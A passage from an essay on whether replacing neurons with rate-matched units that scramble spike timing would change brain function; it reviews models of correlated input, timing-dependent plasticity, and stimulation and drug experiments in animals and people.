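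Real neurons are less extreme than either of these two. They also have inhibitory inputs, and their voltage leaks away gradually instead of vanishing after 5 milliseconds. *Less is more* uses a somewhat more realistic version of the toy model. It has 200 random excitatory inputs, and each input spike produces a current lasting 10 milliseconds. A constant subtracted from the total stands in for inhibition, and the neuron fires when the net input exceeds 20. Copying some of the same spikes into all the inputs leaves their rates unchanged but makes the very large net inputs that cross the threshold more common.

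Matching each neuron's firing rate therefore preserves rates across the network only where the receiving neurons ignore timing, at least on the scale on which the units scramble it. A rate-matched unit also gives the right rate only for the inputs it receives, which may differ from those the original neuron would have received. If surgeons also replaced the receiving neuron in the toy model, its unit would fall almost silent too, as the neuron itself would have in response to scattered spikes. Activity could die out across the network even if every unit met its specification.

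### When coincidences change the output rate

Cortical neurons could resemble either the counting neuron or the coincidence-detecting one, depending on their balance of excitation and inhibition. Salinas and Sejnowski (2000), in *Impact of Correlated Synaptic Input on Output Firing Rate and Variability*, worked this out with a model in which each excitatory spike raises the voltage by a fixed step and each inhibitory spike lowers it. The model describes its input by μ, the average net number of excitatory spikes per time step after subtracting inhibition and leakage, and σ, the typical size of the random fluctuations around that average.

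If excitation clearly outweighs inhibition and the fluctuations are small, the voltage climbs steadily to the threshold and the output rate R is roughly

R ≈ μ / (Δt × (N_θ − N_reset))

Here Δt is the length of a time step, N_θ is the net number of excitatory spikes needed to get from rest to threshold, and N_reset is the level from which the neuron starts again after firing. The formula no longer includes the fluctuations, so this is the counting neuron again, and coincidences among its inputs don't affect its output rate.

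If excitation and inhibition cancel on average, μ is zero. The neuron then fires only when a fluctuation happens to carry its voltage over the threshold:

R = σ² / (Δt × ((N_θ + σ)² − N_reset²))

Coincidences matter here because they make the fluctuations larger. For M excitatory and M inhibitory inputs that all fire at a low rate r and have equally strong effects, the formula is

σ² = r Δt M × (2 + M(ρ_EE + ρ_II − 2ρ_EI))

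The three ρ terms are the correlations between pairs of excitatory inputs, pairs of inhibitory inputs and mixed pairs. Because they are multiplied by M, even very weak correlations can change σ² substantially. With 1,000 inputs of each kind, a correlation of only 0.002 among the excitatory ones doubles σ². If the fluctuations are small compared with the distance to the threshold, the firing rate roughly doubles too.

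Salinas and Sejnowski checked these predictions by simulating a more realistic neuron with 160 excitatory and 40 inhibitory inputs. When the excitatory inputs shared a tenth of the random signals that drove them, a balanced neuron fired about 60% more often than it did with independent inputs. Sharing about 15% doubled its rate. Replacing the inputs with independent Poisson units would undo these increases, so the neuron would lose over a third of its spikes in the first case and half in the second, even though every input still had the right rate.

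The effects of correlated inputs can cancel, because an inhibitory spike that arrives together with an excitatory one counteracts it. When all the inputs in the simulation were equally correlated, the increase in output rate practically disappeared. Salinas and Sejnowski use this to explain why an earlier simulation by Shadlen and Newsome found that correlated inputs had no effect on the output rate. In such a case, scrambling spike timing would be harmless once surgeons had replaced all the inputs. But correlations among the inhibitory inputs alone raised the output rate, so if surgeons replaced the excitatory inputs first, the neuron would fire too often until they had replaced the inhibitory ones as well.

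A consistent delay can also change the receiving neuron's firing rate. In another simulation, making excitatory and inhibitory inputs rise and fall together 40 times per second had little effect on the neuron's output. Offsetting the two rhythms by about 6 milliseconds almost doubled its firing compared with uncorrelated inputs. The same delay in every unit would preserve the relative timing of excitation and inhibition, but a delay in only some units might not.

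The size of these effects in a real brain is uncertain. Salinas and Sejnowski say it isn't clear that cortical neurons are ever fully balanced. For a neuron with less inhibition, sharing a tenth of the excitatory drive added only about 10 spikes per second, and the effect mattered most when the neuron was barely firing. The size also depends on the model. In *State transitions through inhibitory interneurons in a cortical network model*, a correlation of 0.0025 between inputs raised a model neuron's output from 10 to 29.5 spikes per second with no change in the input rate, but correlations had less effect on a simpler model neuron. Still, the output rate stays exactly the same only in special cases, so anyone who claims a network match would need to show that the brain is one of them.

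The brain may use this sensitivity. *Correlated Neuronal Activity and the Flow of Neural Information* (Salinas and Sejnowski, 2001) reviews evidence that correlated fluctuations help control which signals get through in the cortex, for example in attention. If so, units with correct firing rates might still make it harder for a person to pick out one voice in a crowded room.

The effects could also loop back, since most cortical neurons belong to feedback circuits. *Decorrelation of Neural-Network Activity by Inhibitory Feedback* (Tetzlaff, Helias and colleagues, 2012) found that inhibitory neurons in model networks suppress correlations between other neurons and limit fluctuations in population activity. This works only if the inhibition responds to the network's most recent activity. An inhibitory Poisson unit that estimated its rate over a full second would deliver the right amount of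 inhibition on average, but much of it would come too late to cancel a fluctuation lasting a few hundredths of a second.

### Normal neurons in an abnormal pattern

A group of neurons can fire in an orderly joint pattern even if each neuron fires irregularly. Scrambling spike timing can therefore disrupt that pattern even if each unit is no more erratic than the neuron it replaces.

Suppose the volleys in the toy model come at random moments instead of every 100 milliseconds, still averaging 10 per second. Each input is then a Poisson neuron with exactly the same statistics as its Poisson replacement. Engineers could compare each of the 100 inputs with its replacement, one pair at a time, and no amount of data would reveal a difference. Yet replacing all 100 would cut the receiving neuron's firing from about 10 spikes per second to one every 16 minutes, because the original neurons fire together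 at random moments and the replacements fire independently.

If all 100 units instead shifted their spikes in each volley by the same random amount, each unit would be just as unpredictable as before, but the volleys would stay together and the receiving neuron would still fire 10 times per second. *Uncovering the organization of neural circuits with Generalized Phase Locking Analysis* describes a method that shifts all the recorded neurons' spikes within a window by a single random amount. The neurons keep their relative timing but lose their relationship to the slower electrical rhythm around them. A shared shift in one brain area would likewise break any precise timing between that area and others that had not shifted.

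Stella and colleagues used the opposite procedure to look for joint patterns in the motor cortex of two macaque monkeys as they reached for and grasped an object. They shifted each neuron's whole spike train by its own random amount on each trial, which keeps the intervals within each train but destroys the fine timing between neurons. Some patterns spanning several neurons occurred significantly more often in the real recordings than in the shifted ones, and the patterns differed between stages of the task. Independent rate-matched units would therefore disrupt such patterns in this area. The recordings don't show whether any other neuron responds to the patterns. Brette distinguishes this causal question from whether an observer can detect them.

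Some theorists think an efficient network should produce irregular firing in single neurons. *Predictive Coding of Dynamical Variables in Balanced Spiking Networks* (Boerlin, Machens and Denève, 2013) describes networks in which the whole population represents a signal, such as the position of an arm. Each neuron's voltage reflects the current error in that representation, and the neuron fires only if its spike would reduce the error. Often several neurons could make the same correction, and whichever fires first makes the others' spikes unnecessary. *Rescuing the spike* (Denève, 2013) concludes that the variability of single neurons is not noise, because the population can track the signal closely even though any given neuron seems to fire at random.

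Suppose ten neurons can all make a certain correction, and each time exactly one of them fires, with all ten equally likely. Viewed alone, each neuron appears to fire at random one time in ten. If ten independent units with the same odds replaced them, exactly one would fire only 39% of the time. None would fire 35% of the time, leaving the error in place, and two or more would fire 26% of the time, making the correction too large.

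*Optimal noise level for coding with tightly balanced networks of spiking neurons* shows in general how much accuracy coordination between neurons can add. If N neurons have independent noise and a downstream reader averages over them, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. In a tightly coordinated network, it can shrink in proportion to 1/N. Going from 100 neurons to 10,000 reduces the error tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. Replacement units that scramble spike timing independently would bring a coordinated network closer to the first case. Chalmers argues that a replacement need only be exact down to the level of the brain's own noise. Applying that standard would therefore require measuring the noise in the neurons' joint firing pattern as well as in single neurons.

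The original version of coordinated networks, however, needs spikes to travel between neurons almost instantly. *Poisson balanced spiking networks* (Rullán Buxó and Pillow, 2020) shows that with realistic delays, groups of neurons begin to fire in alternation and the output overshoots. A neuron that fires to correct an error can't stop the others in time, so they all correct it at once. The network becomes accurate and stable again if each neuron fires with a probability that depends on its voltage. This result favors Poisson units whose rates follow the neuron's voltage from moment to moment, but it gives no reason to expect the same from units that match a rate over a second.

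### Rate networks and spiking networks that do the same task

Many artificial networks whose units exchange continuously varying rates instead of spikes can perform a wide range of tasks. In *Using Firing-Rate Dynamics to Train Recurrent Networks of Spiking Model Neurons*, DePasquale, Churchland and Abbott (2016) trained a spiking network by using a rate network to set targets for the inputs to each spiking neuron. The resulting spiking networks could do the same tasks with only slightly more neurons. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* covers 12 tasks for a single spiking network, including comparing two stimuli, remembering one over a delay and responding only after a signal.

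These results show that spikes can carry out computations that a designer has specified in terms of rates, but not that an existing network would still work if its spikes were scrambled. Training adjusts the connections until the network performs well with whatever spike timing it has. The surgeons in the thought experiment keep the connections that the brain formed while its neurons had their original timing.

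The associative memory model in *Spiking representation learning for associative memories* (2024) comes closer to a replacement. In one version, each unit outputs its activity as a number. In another, that number sets the probability of a spike, so the unit fires randomly, much like a Poisson unit. All versions run on the same code, but the designers set the time constant for smoothing signals to 1 millisecond in the rate version, 5 milliseconds for spikes at up to 1,000 per second and 20 milliseconds for spikes at up to 100 per second. Estimating the rate of a sparse random spike train takes longer, so the receiving unit has to average over a longer period. In a brain, rate-matched units would have to work with receiving neurons whose time constants had not been adjusted for them.

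According to *Temporal resolution of spike coding in feedforward networks*, large populations of neurons can represent a changing signal well by their spike counts, while small populations need precisely timed spikes to do as well. Rate-matched units would therefore probably do the least harm where thousands of neurons carry nearly the same signal and the receiving neurons add them up. They would do more harm where a signal passes through only a few cells, even if those cells were no more precise than others.

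### Effects on learning

Scrambling spike timing could also change what a circuit learns, even if the circuit's output stays the same at first. Many synapses become stronger or weaker depending on the order in which the neurons on either side fire, which neuroscientists call spike-timing-dependent plasticity. In the best-known form, the synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens if it fires shortly after. The two spikes usually have to occur within a few tens of milliseconds of each other.

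Suppose the earlier counting neuron had synapses of this kind. On the day of the operation, it would fire 10 times per second whether or not its inputs were scrambled. But scrambling would change the order of spikes at each synapse, so over days or weeks some synapses that would have weakened could strengthen instead. The person might pass every test on leaving hospital and still be unable to learn a new piano piece. This matters for Chalmers's grain because behavioural dispositions include what a person would do after a month of lessons.

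Experiments on brain slices suggest how much scrambling it would take. In *Robustness of STDP to spike timing jitter*, Cui, Prokin and colleagues (2018) studied synapses between the cortex and the striatum, a region involved in movement and habits. These synapses strengthen when the receiving neuron fires first, the reverse of the usual rule. The researchers paired spikes on the two sides of the synapse once per second and randomly varied the gap between them.

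When the receiving neuron fired first in 100 pairings, with almost constant gaps between the two neurons' spikes, the synapse strengthened to about 149% of its original level. This effect disappeared when the standard deviation of the gaps exceeded 3 milliseconds. Two other forms of plasticity, which depend on the brain's own cannabis-like molecules, tolerated more jitter. Weakening after 100 pairings in the opposite order persisted with jitter of up to about 10 milliseconds, and strengthening after only 10 pairings persisted with up to about 8 milliseconds. The first form also tolerated more jitter when pairings were more frequent or more numerous. The same amount of jitter could therefore stop learning at some synapses but not others, and could affect only some forms of learning at a single synapse.

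These experiments may exaggerate the importance of timing, because they used evenly spaced pairings, whereas natural firing is irregular. Graupner and Ostojic (2013), in *Natural firing patterns reduce sensitivity of synaptic plasticity to spike-timing*, reached that conclusion from several mathematical models. Dembitskaya, Valtcheva and colleagues (2026), in *Irregular and bursty neuronal firing extend spike-timing dependent plasticity window*, tested it in slices from the same pathway in rats. They kept the gap between the two neurons' spikes fixed but delivered the pairs at random times, as in a Poisson process. At one pair per second, the strengthening spread to wider gaps and the weakening disappeared. At three pairs per second, the synapse strengthened by roughly 30 to 45% at every gap tested, from about −140 to +160 milliseconds, so it no longer mattered which neuron fired first.

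If changes in a synapse's strength don't depend on the order of spikes, rate-matched units can change that order without affecting them, but the same experiment shows that other features of timing still matter. With 100 pairs at an average of three per second, all of the gaps in that comparison produced strengthening when the spacing between pairs was irregular, and none did when it was regular. The researchers traced most of the effect to bursts, defined as pairs within 150 milliseconds of one another. At three pairs per second, bursts contained only about 60% of the spikes but produced as much strengthening on their own as the full sequence did.

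Replacing a regularly firing neuron with a Poisson unit would create bursts that the neuron never produced, while replacing a very bursty neuron with one would remove some bursts. A shuffling unit would keep all the short intervals but could split up a run of them, turning one long burst into several short ones. It is hard to say how far this would alter learning, because the researchers controlled the neurons on both sides of the synapse and kept the gap within each pair constant. A replaced neuron would usually be on only one side, and the gaps would vary from spike to spike.

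## Experiments that fix the number of spikes and vary their timing

Experimenters can come fairly close to the rate-matched case in living animals. They make neurons fire with light or electric current, and change the timing of the stimulation while keeping its amount constant. If the animal then behaves differently, the timing must be the cause. Recordings alone can't establish this.

Electrical stimulation uses brief pulses of current, each of which can make nearby neurons or nerve fibres fire. Optogenetics uses light instead. Researchers first give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, often by injecting a virus that carries its gene. Light can then make those neurons fire, or quieten a patch of cortex by exciting its inhibitory neurons.

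Some experiments keep the total amount of light constant, and others the number of pulses or the recorded firing rate. A rate-matched unit has to preserve the firing rate, but equal numbers of pulses don't guarantee equal numbers of spikes.

If an animal reliably responds differently to two arrangements of the same number of spikes, its behavioural dispositions depend on timing in at least that respect. An identical response to both doesn't rule out a dependence on timing, because the animal might still respond differently in another task.

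### Mice that add up spikes

The best evidence that timing can be irrelevant comes from the visual cortex of mice. Histed and Maunsell (2013), in *Cortical neural populations can guide behavior by integrating inputs linearly*, trained mice to report when light had activated excitatory neurons there. The pulses ranged from short, bright ones, which produced the extra spikes within a few milliseconds, to long, dim ones, which spread them over up to 100 milliseconds. If the mice's brains relied on spikes arriving together, the short pulses should have been easier to detect.

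The total amount of light predicted how often the mice detected it, however long the pulse lasted. Splitting the light into rhythmic trains gave no advantage, even at the beta and gamma frequencies (very roughly 15 to 80 cycles per second) that the cortex produces naturally. The change in firing rate grew in proportion to both the brightness and the duration of the light, so the total light was also a good guide to the total number of extra spikes. The mice's behaviour followed that total, regardless of when the spikes occurred within about 100 milliseconds.

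The light had a very small effect on each neuron. Over 100 milliseconds, the average firing rate rose by 1.1 spikes per second, which comes to 0.11 extra spikes per neuron, or about one extra spike for every nine neurons.

This is surprising because individual neurons, like the one in the earlier toy model, can depend heavily on coincidences. Histed and Maunsell attribute the difference to background activity. A neuron in a working brain constantly receives other input, which keeps its voltage moving up and down, so a weak push can make a spike slightly more likely without having to lift the voltage all the way from rest to the threshold.

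Suppose that background activity spreads the voltages of 1,000 neurons evenly over the 20 millivolts below the threshold. A push of 1 millivolt makes the 50 neurons closest to the threshold fire. Two such pushes at the same moment add up to 2 millivolts and make 100 neurons fire. If the second push comes after the background has spread the voltages out again, each push makes 50 neurons fire, so the total is still 100. Without background activity, all 1,000 neurons would sit 20 millivolts below the threshold, and twenty pushes would make all of them fire if they arrived simultaneously but none if they arrived separately.

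The explanation works only for weak inputs. In the same example, a push of 20 millivolts already makes all 1,000 neurons fire, so doubling it adds nothing. The explanation also requires background activity. The mice tolerated changes in the timing of about one extra spike per nine neurons, but the experiment did not alter the timing of the background activity. Replacing a whole area with rate-matched units would scramble that timing as well.

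The 100-millisecond window over which the mice added up spikes is the most useful part of the result for judging the replacement units. A jittering unit that moves spikes by up to 25 milliseconds would leave most of them within that window, but a shuffling unit that rearranges spikes across a whole second would not.

*Mice Preferentially Use Increases in Cerebral Cortex Spiking to Detect Changes*, by Cone, Bade and colleagues (2020), also supports the idea that mice add up spikes. The researchers trained mice on visual detection tasks and used light to add or remove spikes in the primary visual cortex (V1). Adding spikes always improved detection and removing them always made it worse, even when the researchers did both to the same neurons. The mice did not use a sudden drop in firing as a signal that something had appeared, although it could have served as one. According to the preprint,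 *Perceptual detection depends on spike count integration*, they relied on the accumulated number of spikes and not on momentary changes in firing. This is less direct evidence about timing than the earlier experiment, because the number of spikes changed too.

*Integration of cortical population signals for visual perception* contains another negative result, from an experiment in which animals detected faint visual patterns while light pulses stimulated their visual cortex. The researchers found no significant differences between pulse frequencies of 15 to 50 per second. But they used 35 pulses per second in 85% of sessions, leaving few for comparison. The number of pulses also wasn't constant, since over the average stimulation period of 315 milliseconds the slowest trains would have contained about 5 pulses and the fastest about 16.

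### When a spike counts

Even an animal that only adds up spikes has to start and stop adding at some point. *Perceptual Weighting of Mouse V1 Spikes Revealed by Optogenetic White Noise Stimulation* (Day-Cooney, 2021) measured when spikes in V1 influence a mouse's decision. Ten mice learned to release a lever as soon as a small striped patch appeared on a screen. On a third to a half of the trials, randomly flickering light excited inhibitory neurons in V1, which suppressed the neurons around them.

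Day-Cooney then averaged the light patterns from the trials on which the mice had detected the patch. At any moment when the light made no difference, it should have been on in about half of these trials. A dip below half means that the mice did better when the light was off at that moment. Over 216 sessions, the dip was deepest 52 milliseconds after the patch appeared. The light had no obvious effect after 120 milliseconds, even though the patch stayed on until the mouse responded, which typically took about 350 milliseconds.

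The light took about 12 milliseconds to have its main effect on V1 spikes. When Day-Cooney accounted for the full time course of that effect, the critical moment moved to 68 milliseconds, close to the peak of V1's response to the patch. The neurons kept firing above their normal level for some time afterwards, but these later spikes had little or no detectable influence on what the mouse did.

The experiment wasn't designed to keep the number of spikes constant, and the light reduced firing slightly overall. Still, it shows that if a replacement unit moved a spike from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the patch appeared, the mouse would lose a spike that helped it see the patch and gain one that came too late to help, even though the spike count for that second would be the same. A Poisson unit that estimated its rate over a full second would shift many spikes in this way, because it would flatten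 the brief peak in firing that the mice relied on.

This fits the finding that mice add up spikes over 100 milliseconds. The exact order of the spikes within the critical stretch may not matter much, but the stretch comes at a fixed time relative to the stimulus. A rate measured every 20 milliseconds captures most of the peak, which a rate measured once per second misses completely.

### Slow fluctuations shared by many neurons

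In *Optogenetically induced low-frequency correlations impair perception*, Nandy, Nassi and colleagues (2019) came closer to the thought experiment by recording firing rates and keeping them the same. In two macaque monkeys, they studied area V4, a part of the visual cortex where attention strongly affects how neurons fire. When a monkey attends to a place in its view, the V4 neurons that respond to that place fluctuate together less than usual. Earlier researchers had estimated that this reduction accounts for about 80% of the benefit of attention, but nobody had directly tested whether shared fluctuations make perception worse.

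Shared fluctuations could do harm because averaging doesn't remove them. Suppose a downstream circuit averages the responses of 100 equally noisy neurons. If their noise is independent, the average is a tenth as noisy as a single neuron. If the noise in every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the average is about a third as noisy, and adding more neurons barely helps.

While the monkey kept its eyes on a central point, a striped patch flashed on and off on each side. At an unpredictable moment, one patch changed its angle by 1 to 15 degrees, and the monkey earned a reward by looking at it. A cue had told the monkey which patch to watch, and it was right 95% of the time. On some trials, the researchers shone light on a small group of V4 neurons and made its brightness rise and fall smoothly four to five times per second.

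The researchers adjusted the light to change the timing of the neurons' spikes but not their number. This was possible because neurons fire less for a while after the light has excited them. In recordings from 94 units (single neurons or small clusters), the average firing rate did not change significantly, but the neurons fired in time with the light. Correlations between neurons rose to about the level the researchers saw when the monkey was attending elsewhere.

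With the light on, the change of angle had to be larger for the monkeys to notice it, but only when they were attending to the patch that the stimulated neurons responded to. When the light varied 20 times per second instead, the neurons again synchronized and their average rate stayed the same, but the monkeys' performance did not change significantly. In the 15 sessions where the researchers could compare both frequencies, the effect of the slower-varying light narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), and the faster-varying light had no detectable effect (p = 0.7).

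The researchers ruled out several other explanations. The light did not change how the neurons responded to different angles, and lighting a spot a few millimetres away or outside the brain did not affect behaviour. The recordings also gave some positive support. In the sessions when the monkey's performance suffered most, the V4 responses to the changed and unchanged patches became harder to tell apart on trials in which the monkey missed the change.

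The difference between slow and fast light may arise because later stages of the brain count V4 spikes over a short window. In 100 milliseconds, light that varies 20 times per second goes through two full cycles, so the extra and missing spikes cancel out. Light that varies four or five times per second goes through at most half a cycle, so the count comes out too high or too low. If so, the monkeys, like the mice, would be sensitive to spike counts over roughly a tenth of a second and not to finer timing. But we would then expect the monkeys' performance to depend on where in the light's cycle the changed patch appeared, and Nandy and colleagues found no such dependence.

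The result also leaves open the possibility that rate-matched units could improve performance. Independent units that matched rates over a full second would smooth out fluctuations that occur four or five times per second, and so weaken the correlations that harmed the monkeys' performance. They would also smooth out the response to a patch that is on for only 200 milliseconds, which would probably hurt performance more than the weaker correlations helped it. But if the monkey did get better at the task, that would also be a change in its behavioural dispositions.

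### Regular and irregular pulses

Spike timing can also matter little when monkeys judge touch. Experimenters trained monkeys to feel two vibrations on a fingertip and indicate whether the second had a higher or lower frequency than the first. The vibrations caused flutter, a sensation that people and monkeys feel at about 5 to 50 vibrations per second. The experimenters then replaced the second vibration with pulses of current into area 3b, part of the primary touch cortex. The monkeys still compared the frequencies reliably, and they did almost as well when the pulses came at irregular intervals with the same average frequency.

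Many neurons in this area fire in step with a vibration, so the monkeys' brains had precise timing available, but they didn't need it for this task. The task was to judge average frequency, which irregular timing doesn't change. The monkeys might therefore have felt the irregularity and ignored it because it brought no reward.

O'Doherty and colleagues found such a difference with a different task, in which monkeys learned to tell periodic pulse trains from aperiodic ones with the same average rate to earn a reward. *The role of stimulus periodicity on spinal cord stimulation-induced artificial sensations* (Slack, Zeiser and Yadav, 2024) describes a similar experiment in seven rats with electrodes over the spinal cord. Each stimulus lasted two seconds, and all trains at a given frequency had the same number of pulses, such as 100 at 50 pulses per second.

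The researchers measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the intervals between pulses by the average interval. A perfectly regular train of pulses scores 0, and a Poisson process, like the output of a Poisson unit, scores 1. In the first task, the rats went to one water port if they felt a stimulus and to another if they didn't. They detected irregular trains at lower currents than regular ones at 20 and 50 pulses per second, but there was no such trend at 10, 100 or 200.

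This may be due to rapid bursts of pulses more than to irregularity itself. Slack and colleagues point out that irregular trains contain such bursts. In the most irregular trains, about a quarter of the pulses came at intervals of less than 5 milliseconds at 20 and 50 pulses per second, but none did at 10 pulses per second. In an earlier experiment, monkeys needed only two or three pulses to feel a stimulus at 200 pulses per second or more, so a single rapid burst could have been enough for the rats. The regular and irregular trains contained the same number of pulses over two seconds but not over every tenth of a second, so a rat that only counted pulses over short windows would also have found the irregular trains easier to detect.

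In the second task, five rats had to tell irregular trains from regular ones at the same current. All five learned to after 8 to 34 days of practice. The researchers then made the two trains more alike to find the smallest difference the rats could still detect in 75% of trials.

| Pulses per second | Smallest difference from a train with irregularity 1 | Smallest difference from a train with irregularity 0 |
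|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 200 | 0.86 | 0.73 |

At 20 pulses per second, the rats could therefore tell a Poisson-like train from one with an irregularity of about 0.63, but they could tell a perfectly regular train only from a very irregular one. This is surprising, because a single misplaced beat is easy to hear in a regular rhythm. Slack and colleagues speculate that regular stimulation seems unnatural to the brain, which makes changes in it harder to interpret.

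The most regular neuron in the earlier simulations had an irregularity of 0.4, so replacing it with a Poisson unit would raise the irregularity by 0.6. A rough comparison with these figures suggests that if a whole bundle of nerve fibres changed this much at once, rats with this training would probably notice at 20 pulses per second, barely notice at 50 or 100, and not notice at 200.

The rats may have been detecting something other than irregularity itself. The researchers used the same fixed pattern throughout for each level of irregularity at each frequency, so a rat could have learned to wait for a burst at a particular moment. The irregular trains may also have felt stronger. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that trains with the same total charge may differ in perceived intensity, although they think the rats were responding to the temporal pattern. This possibility is most serious at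 20 and 50 pulses per second, where irregular trains were easier to detect. In either case, the rats responded differently to trains with the same number of pulses, which shows that some rearrangements of the pulses affect behaviour.

### The felt frequency of a vibration

People can describe how two stimuli feel different, which a rat picking the correct water port cannot do. Researchers in Sydney and their colleagues have found a way to control the timing of spikes in human touch nerves without surgery. *Tapping Into the Language of Touch* (Vickery, Ng and colleagues, 2020) describes how they tap the skin. Each tap lasts only about as long as a spike, so the pattern of taps sets the pattern of spikes in the nerve.

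Researchers grouped spikes into short bursts to separate the effects of firing rate and burst rate on the felt frequency of a vibration. The felt frequency depended on the silent gap between the end of one burst and the start of the next, not on either rate. In the simplest version of this rule, a train of bursts feels like a regular train whose intervals are as long as the gap.

The following made-up trains show what this rule predicts.

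| Train | Spikes per second | Repetitions per second | Silent gap | Predicted felt frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One spike every 25 ms | 40 | 40 | 25 ms | 40 per second |
| Two spikes 5 ms apart, every 50 ms | 40 | 20 | 45 ms | 22 per second |
| Three spikes 5 ms apart, every 55 ms | 55 | 18 | 45 ms | 22 per second |

The first two trains have the same number of spikes in every 50 milliseconds, but the second should feel little more than half as fast as the first. The third has more spikes than the second but should feel equally fast. A replacement unit in a touch nerve could therefore match the spike count in every 50 milliseconds, a far stricter requirement than matching the count per second, and still make a vibration feel wrong.

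The rule doesn't depend on taps. Ng, Olausson and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal patterns in electrical nerve stimulation*, delivered the bursts as electrical pulses, which activate a different mix of nerve fibres, and found that the rule's predictions still held. A later paper from the group, *Multiplexing intensity and frequency sensations for artificial touch by modulating temporal features*, repeats the finding and states that the scheme also works for audible clicks. It leaves open what the number of spikes in a burst contributes. One hypothesis is that the brain uses this number to judge a vibration's strength and the gap to judge its frequency.

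These experiments bear on how a vibration feels as well as whether a person detects it. A person can clearly feel both of the first two trains and can report that they feel different. If rate-matched units replaced the fibres from someone's fingertip, that person might still feel every vibration, but an electric razor might seem to vibrate more slowly.

But here the report and, as far as anyone can tell, the experience change together. Chalmers's critics worried about cases in which experience changes and reports stay the same. On Chalmers's criterion, the grain would have to be fine enough to include the gaps between bursts in these nerves, because changing them changes the report. His principle would therefore not cover units that altered those gaps.

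These experiments also don't show that experience depends on precise timing inside the brain. Spikes in a nerve affect experience only through their effects further along. Neurons higher up could convert a 45-millisecond gap into a particular firing rate, and after that stage rate-matched units might do no harm. Any such conversion seems to be incomplete when the signals reach the cortex. *Multiplexing Stimulus Information through Rate and Temporal Codes in Primate Somatosensory Cortex* reports recordings in which the same groups of neurons carried the strength of a vibration in their activity over tens to hundreds of milliseconds and its frequency in spikes timed to about a millisecond.

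More recent work has tried to reproduce natural patterns in the cortex itself. The title of a 2025 paper by Hobbs, Greenspon and colleagues, *Biomimetic stimulation patterns drive natural artificial touch percepts using intracortical microstimulation*, indicates that stimulation imitating natural activity produced natural-feeling touch in people. This suggests that the pattern of stimulation in the human touch cortex affects how a touch feels. Attributing the effect to timing alone would require comparing natural and unnatural patterns with the same number and strength of pulses.

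### Why some rearrangements matter and others do not

Many of these results fit together if the brain counts spikes over short windows, so that moving a spike matters only if it lands in a different window. In the mouse visual cortex, the window seems to last about 100 milliseconds, starting shortly after the stimulus appears. The results with slow and fast light in V4 and the lower detection thresholds for irregular trains in rats would fit a window of similar length, though neither experiment measured one.

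If nothing else about timing mattered, engineers could build safe replacements fairly easily. A unit that matched its neuron's spike count every 10 or 20 milliseconds would pass most of these tests, even if it ignored finer timing. It would fail only when one of its windows straddled the start or end of the brain's window, and then its count would be off by only about one spike.

Touch fits this picture less well. A regular train and one made of pairs differ only in intervals of less than 50 milliseconds, and people feel this as a difference in speed. This makes sense because the tasks differ. To detect a faint patch, a mouse needs to know only whether the total activity in its visual cortex is higher than usual. The frequency of a vibration, however, depends on timing. An animal that ignored intervals could not distinguish a few strong pulses per second from many weak ones unless the neurons'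 total activity happened to differ.

The human results are still partly at odds with those from monkeys. If people treat spikes that come close together as a single burst, an irregular train, which mixes short and long intervals, should feel slower than a regular train with the same average frequency. But the monkeys judged irregular pulses in the cortex about as accurately as regular ones. Perhaps the irregular trains had too few short intervals to affect the monkeys' judgments, or perhaps the brain works out the gaps before signals reach area 3b, so that pulses delivered there bypass that step. The recordings of precise timing in the touch cortex are some evidence against the second explanation. Testing burst patterns in the nerve and in the cortex of the same animals would help decide between the two.

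The tasks also reward different things. The mice earned water for reporting the light, whether the pulse was short or long, so nothing encouraged them to notice its length. A mouse might experience brief, intense activity differently from longer, weaker activity and still respond the same way to both. Researchers could test this by rewarding mice for telling the two apart, as others rewarded rats and monkeys for telling regular trains from irregular ones. If the mice failed after weeks of practice, the case that timing makes no difference there would be much stronger.

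### How stimulation differs from replacement

Light and electric current activate many cells at once. Each pulse over the spinal cord makes a whole bundle of fibres fire nearly together, whether the train of pulses is regular or irregular. The experiments in rats and monkeys therefore changed a rhythm that all the stimulated cells shared. Independent rate-matched units would instead stop the cells from firing together. An animal could be insensitive to a change in the shared rhythm and still be badly affected by the loss of synchrony, or the other way round.

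The mouse experiment with short and long pulses comes nearest to testing the loss of synchrony, because the longer pulses spread the extra spikes of many neurons over more time. But the mice's own spikes kept whatever coordination they had, including any precise joint patterns of the kind some researchers have reported in other areas. The light in V4 did affect the spikes that neurons fire in response to a picture, but it made them more coordinated, the opposite of what scrambling would do. Nandy and colleagues also concede that the correlations they produced may not resemble those in a normal brain.

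Training complicates the comparison with the thought experiment because it can make animals either more or less likely to notice a difference. With practice, mice can become about ten times better at detecting activity patterns that light produces in their visual cortex, so a trained animal may pick up differences that would never affect an untrained one. But an animal that has learned to rely on the total amount of activity may overlook a difference in timing that its brain would use in ordinary life. The person in the thought experiment would get no training with the new units and no reward for noticing them.

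Finally, most of the tasks use simple stimuli such as a flash, a small change of angle or a buzz on the fingertip. None of the animals had to do anything as complex as recognising a face, following a conversation or catching a ball while its spikes arrived at the wrong times. The stimulation also affected only a small part of the nervous system for a few seconds at a time, so downstream areas could still use normal signals from the rest. A brain may cope well as long as only one patch of cortex receives a rearranged signal, as the toy neuron did with 80 of its 100 inputs replaced.

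## Drugs and recordings in which rate and timing come apart

Unlike brief stimulation with light or electric current, a drug can disturb spike timing throughout a brain region while an animal performs an ordinary task. Some drugs do this while leaving average firing rates almost unchanged, and these are the closest known approximation to a brain with rate-matched units. The best-studied examples act on the same receptors as cannabis.

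### Cannabinoids and memory in rats

Cannabinoids impair hippocampus-dependent memory in both people and animals. In *Cannabinoids reveal importance of spike timing coordination in hippocampal function*, Thome, Buzsáki and colleagues (2006) gave rats either THC, the main active ingredient of cannabis, or the synthetic cannabinoid CP55940, and recorded from many hippocampal neurons at once. CP55940 severely disrupted the coordination of groups of neurons within 100-millisecond windows, but only marginally changed the average firing rates of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons in the hippocampus, and of interneurons, which are mostly inhibitory.

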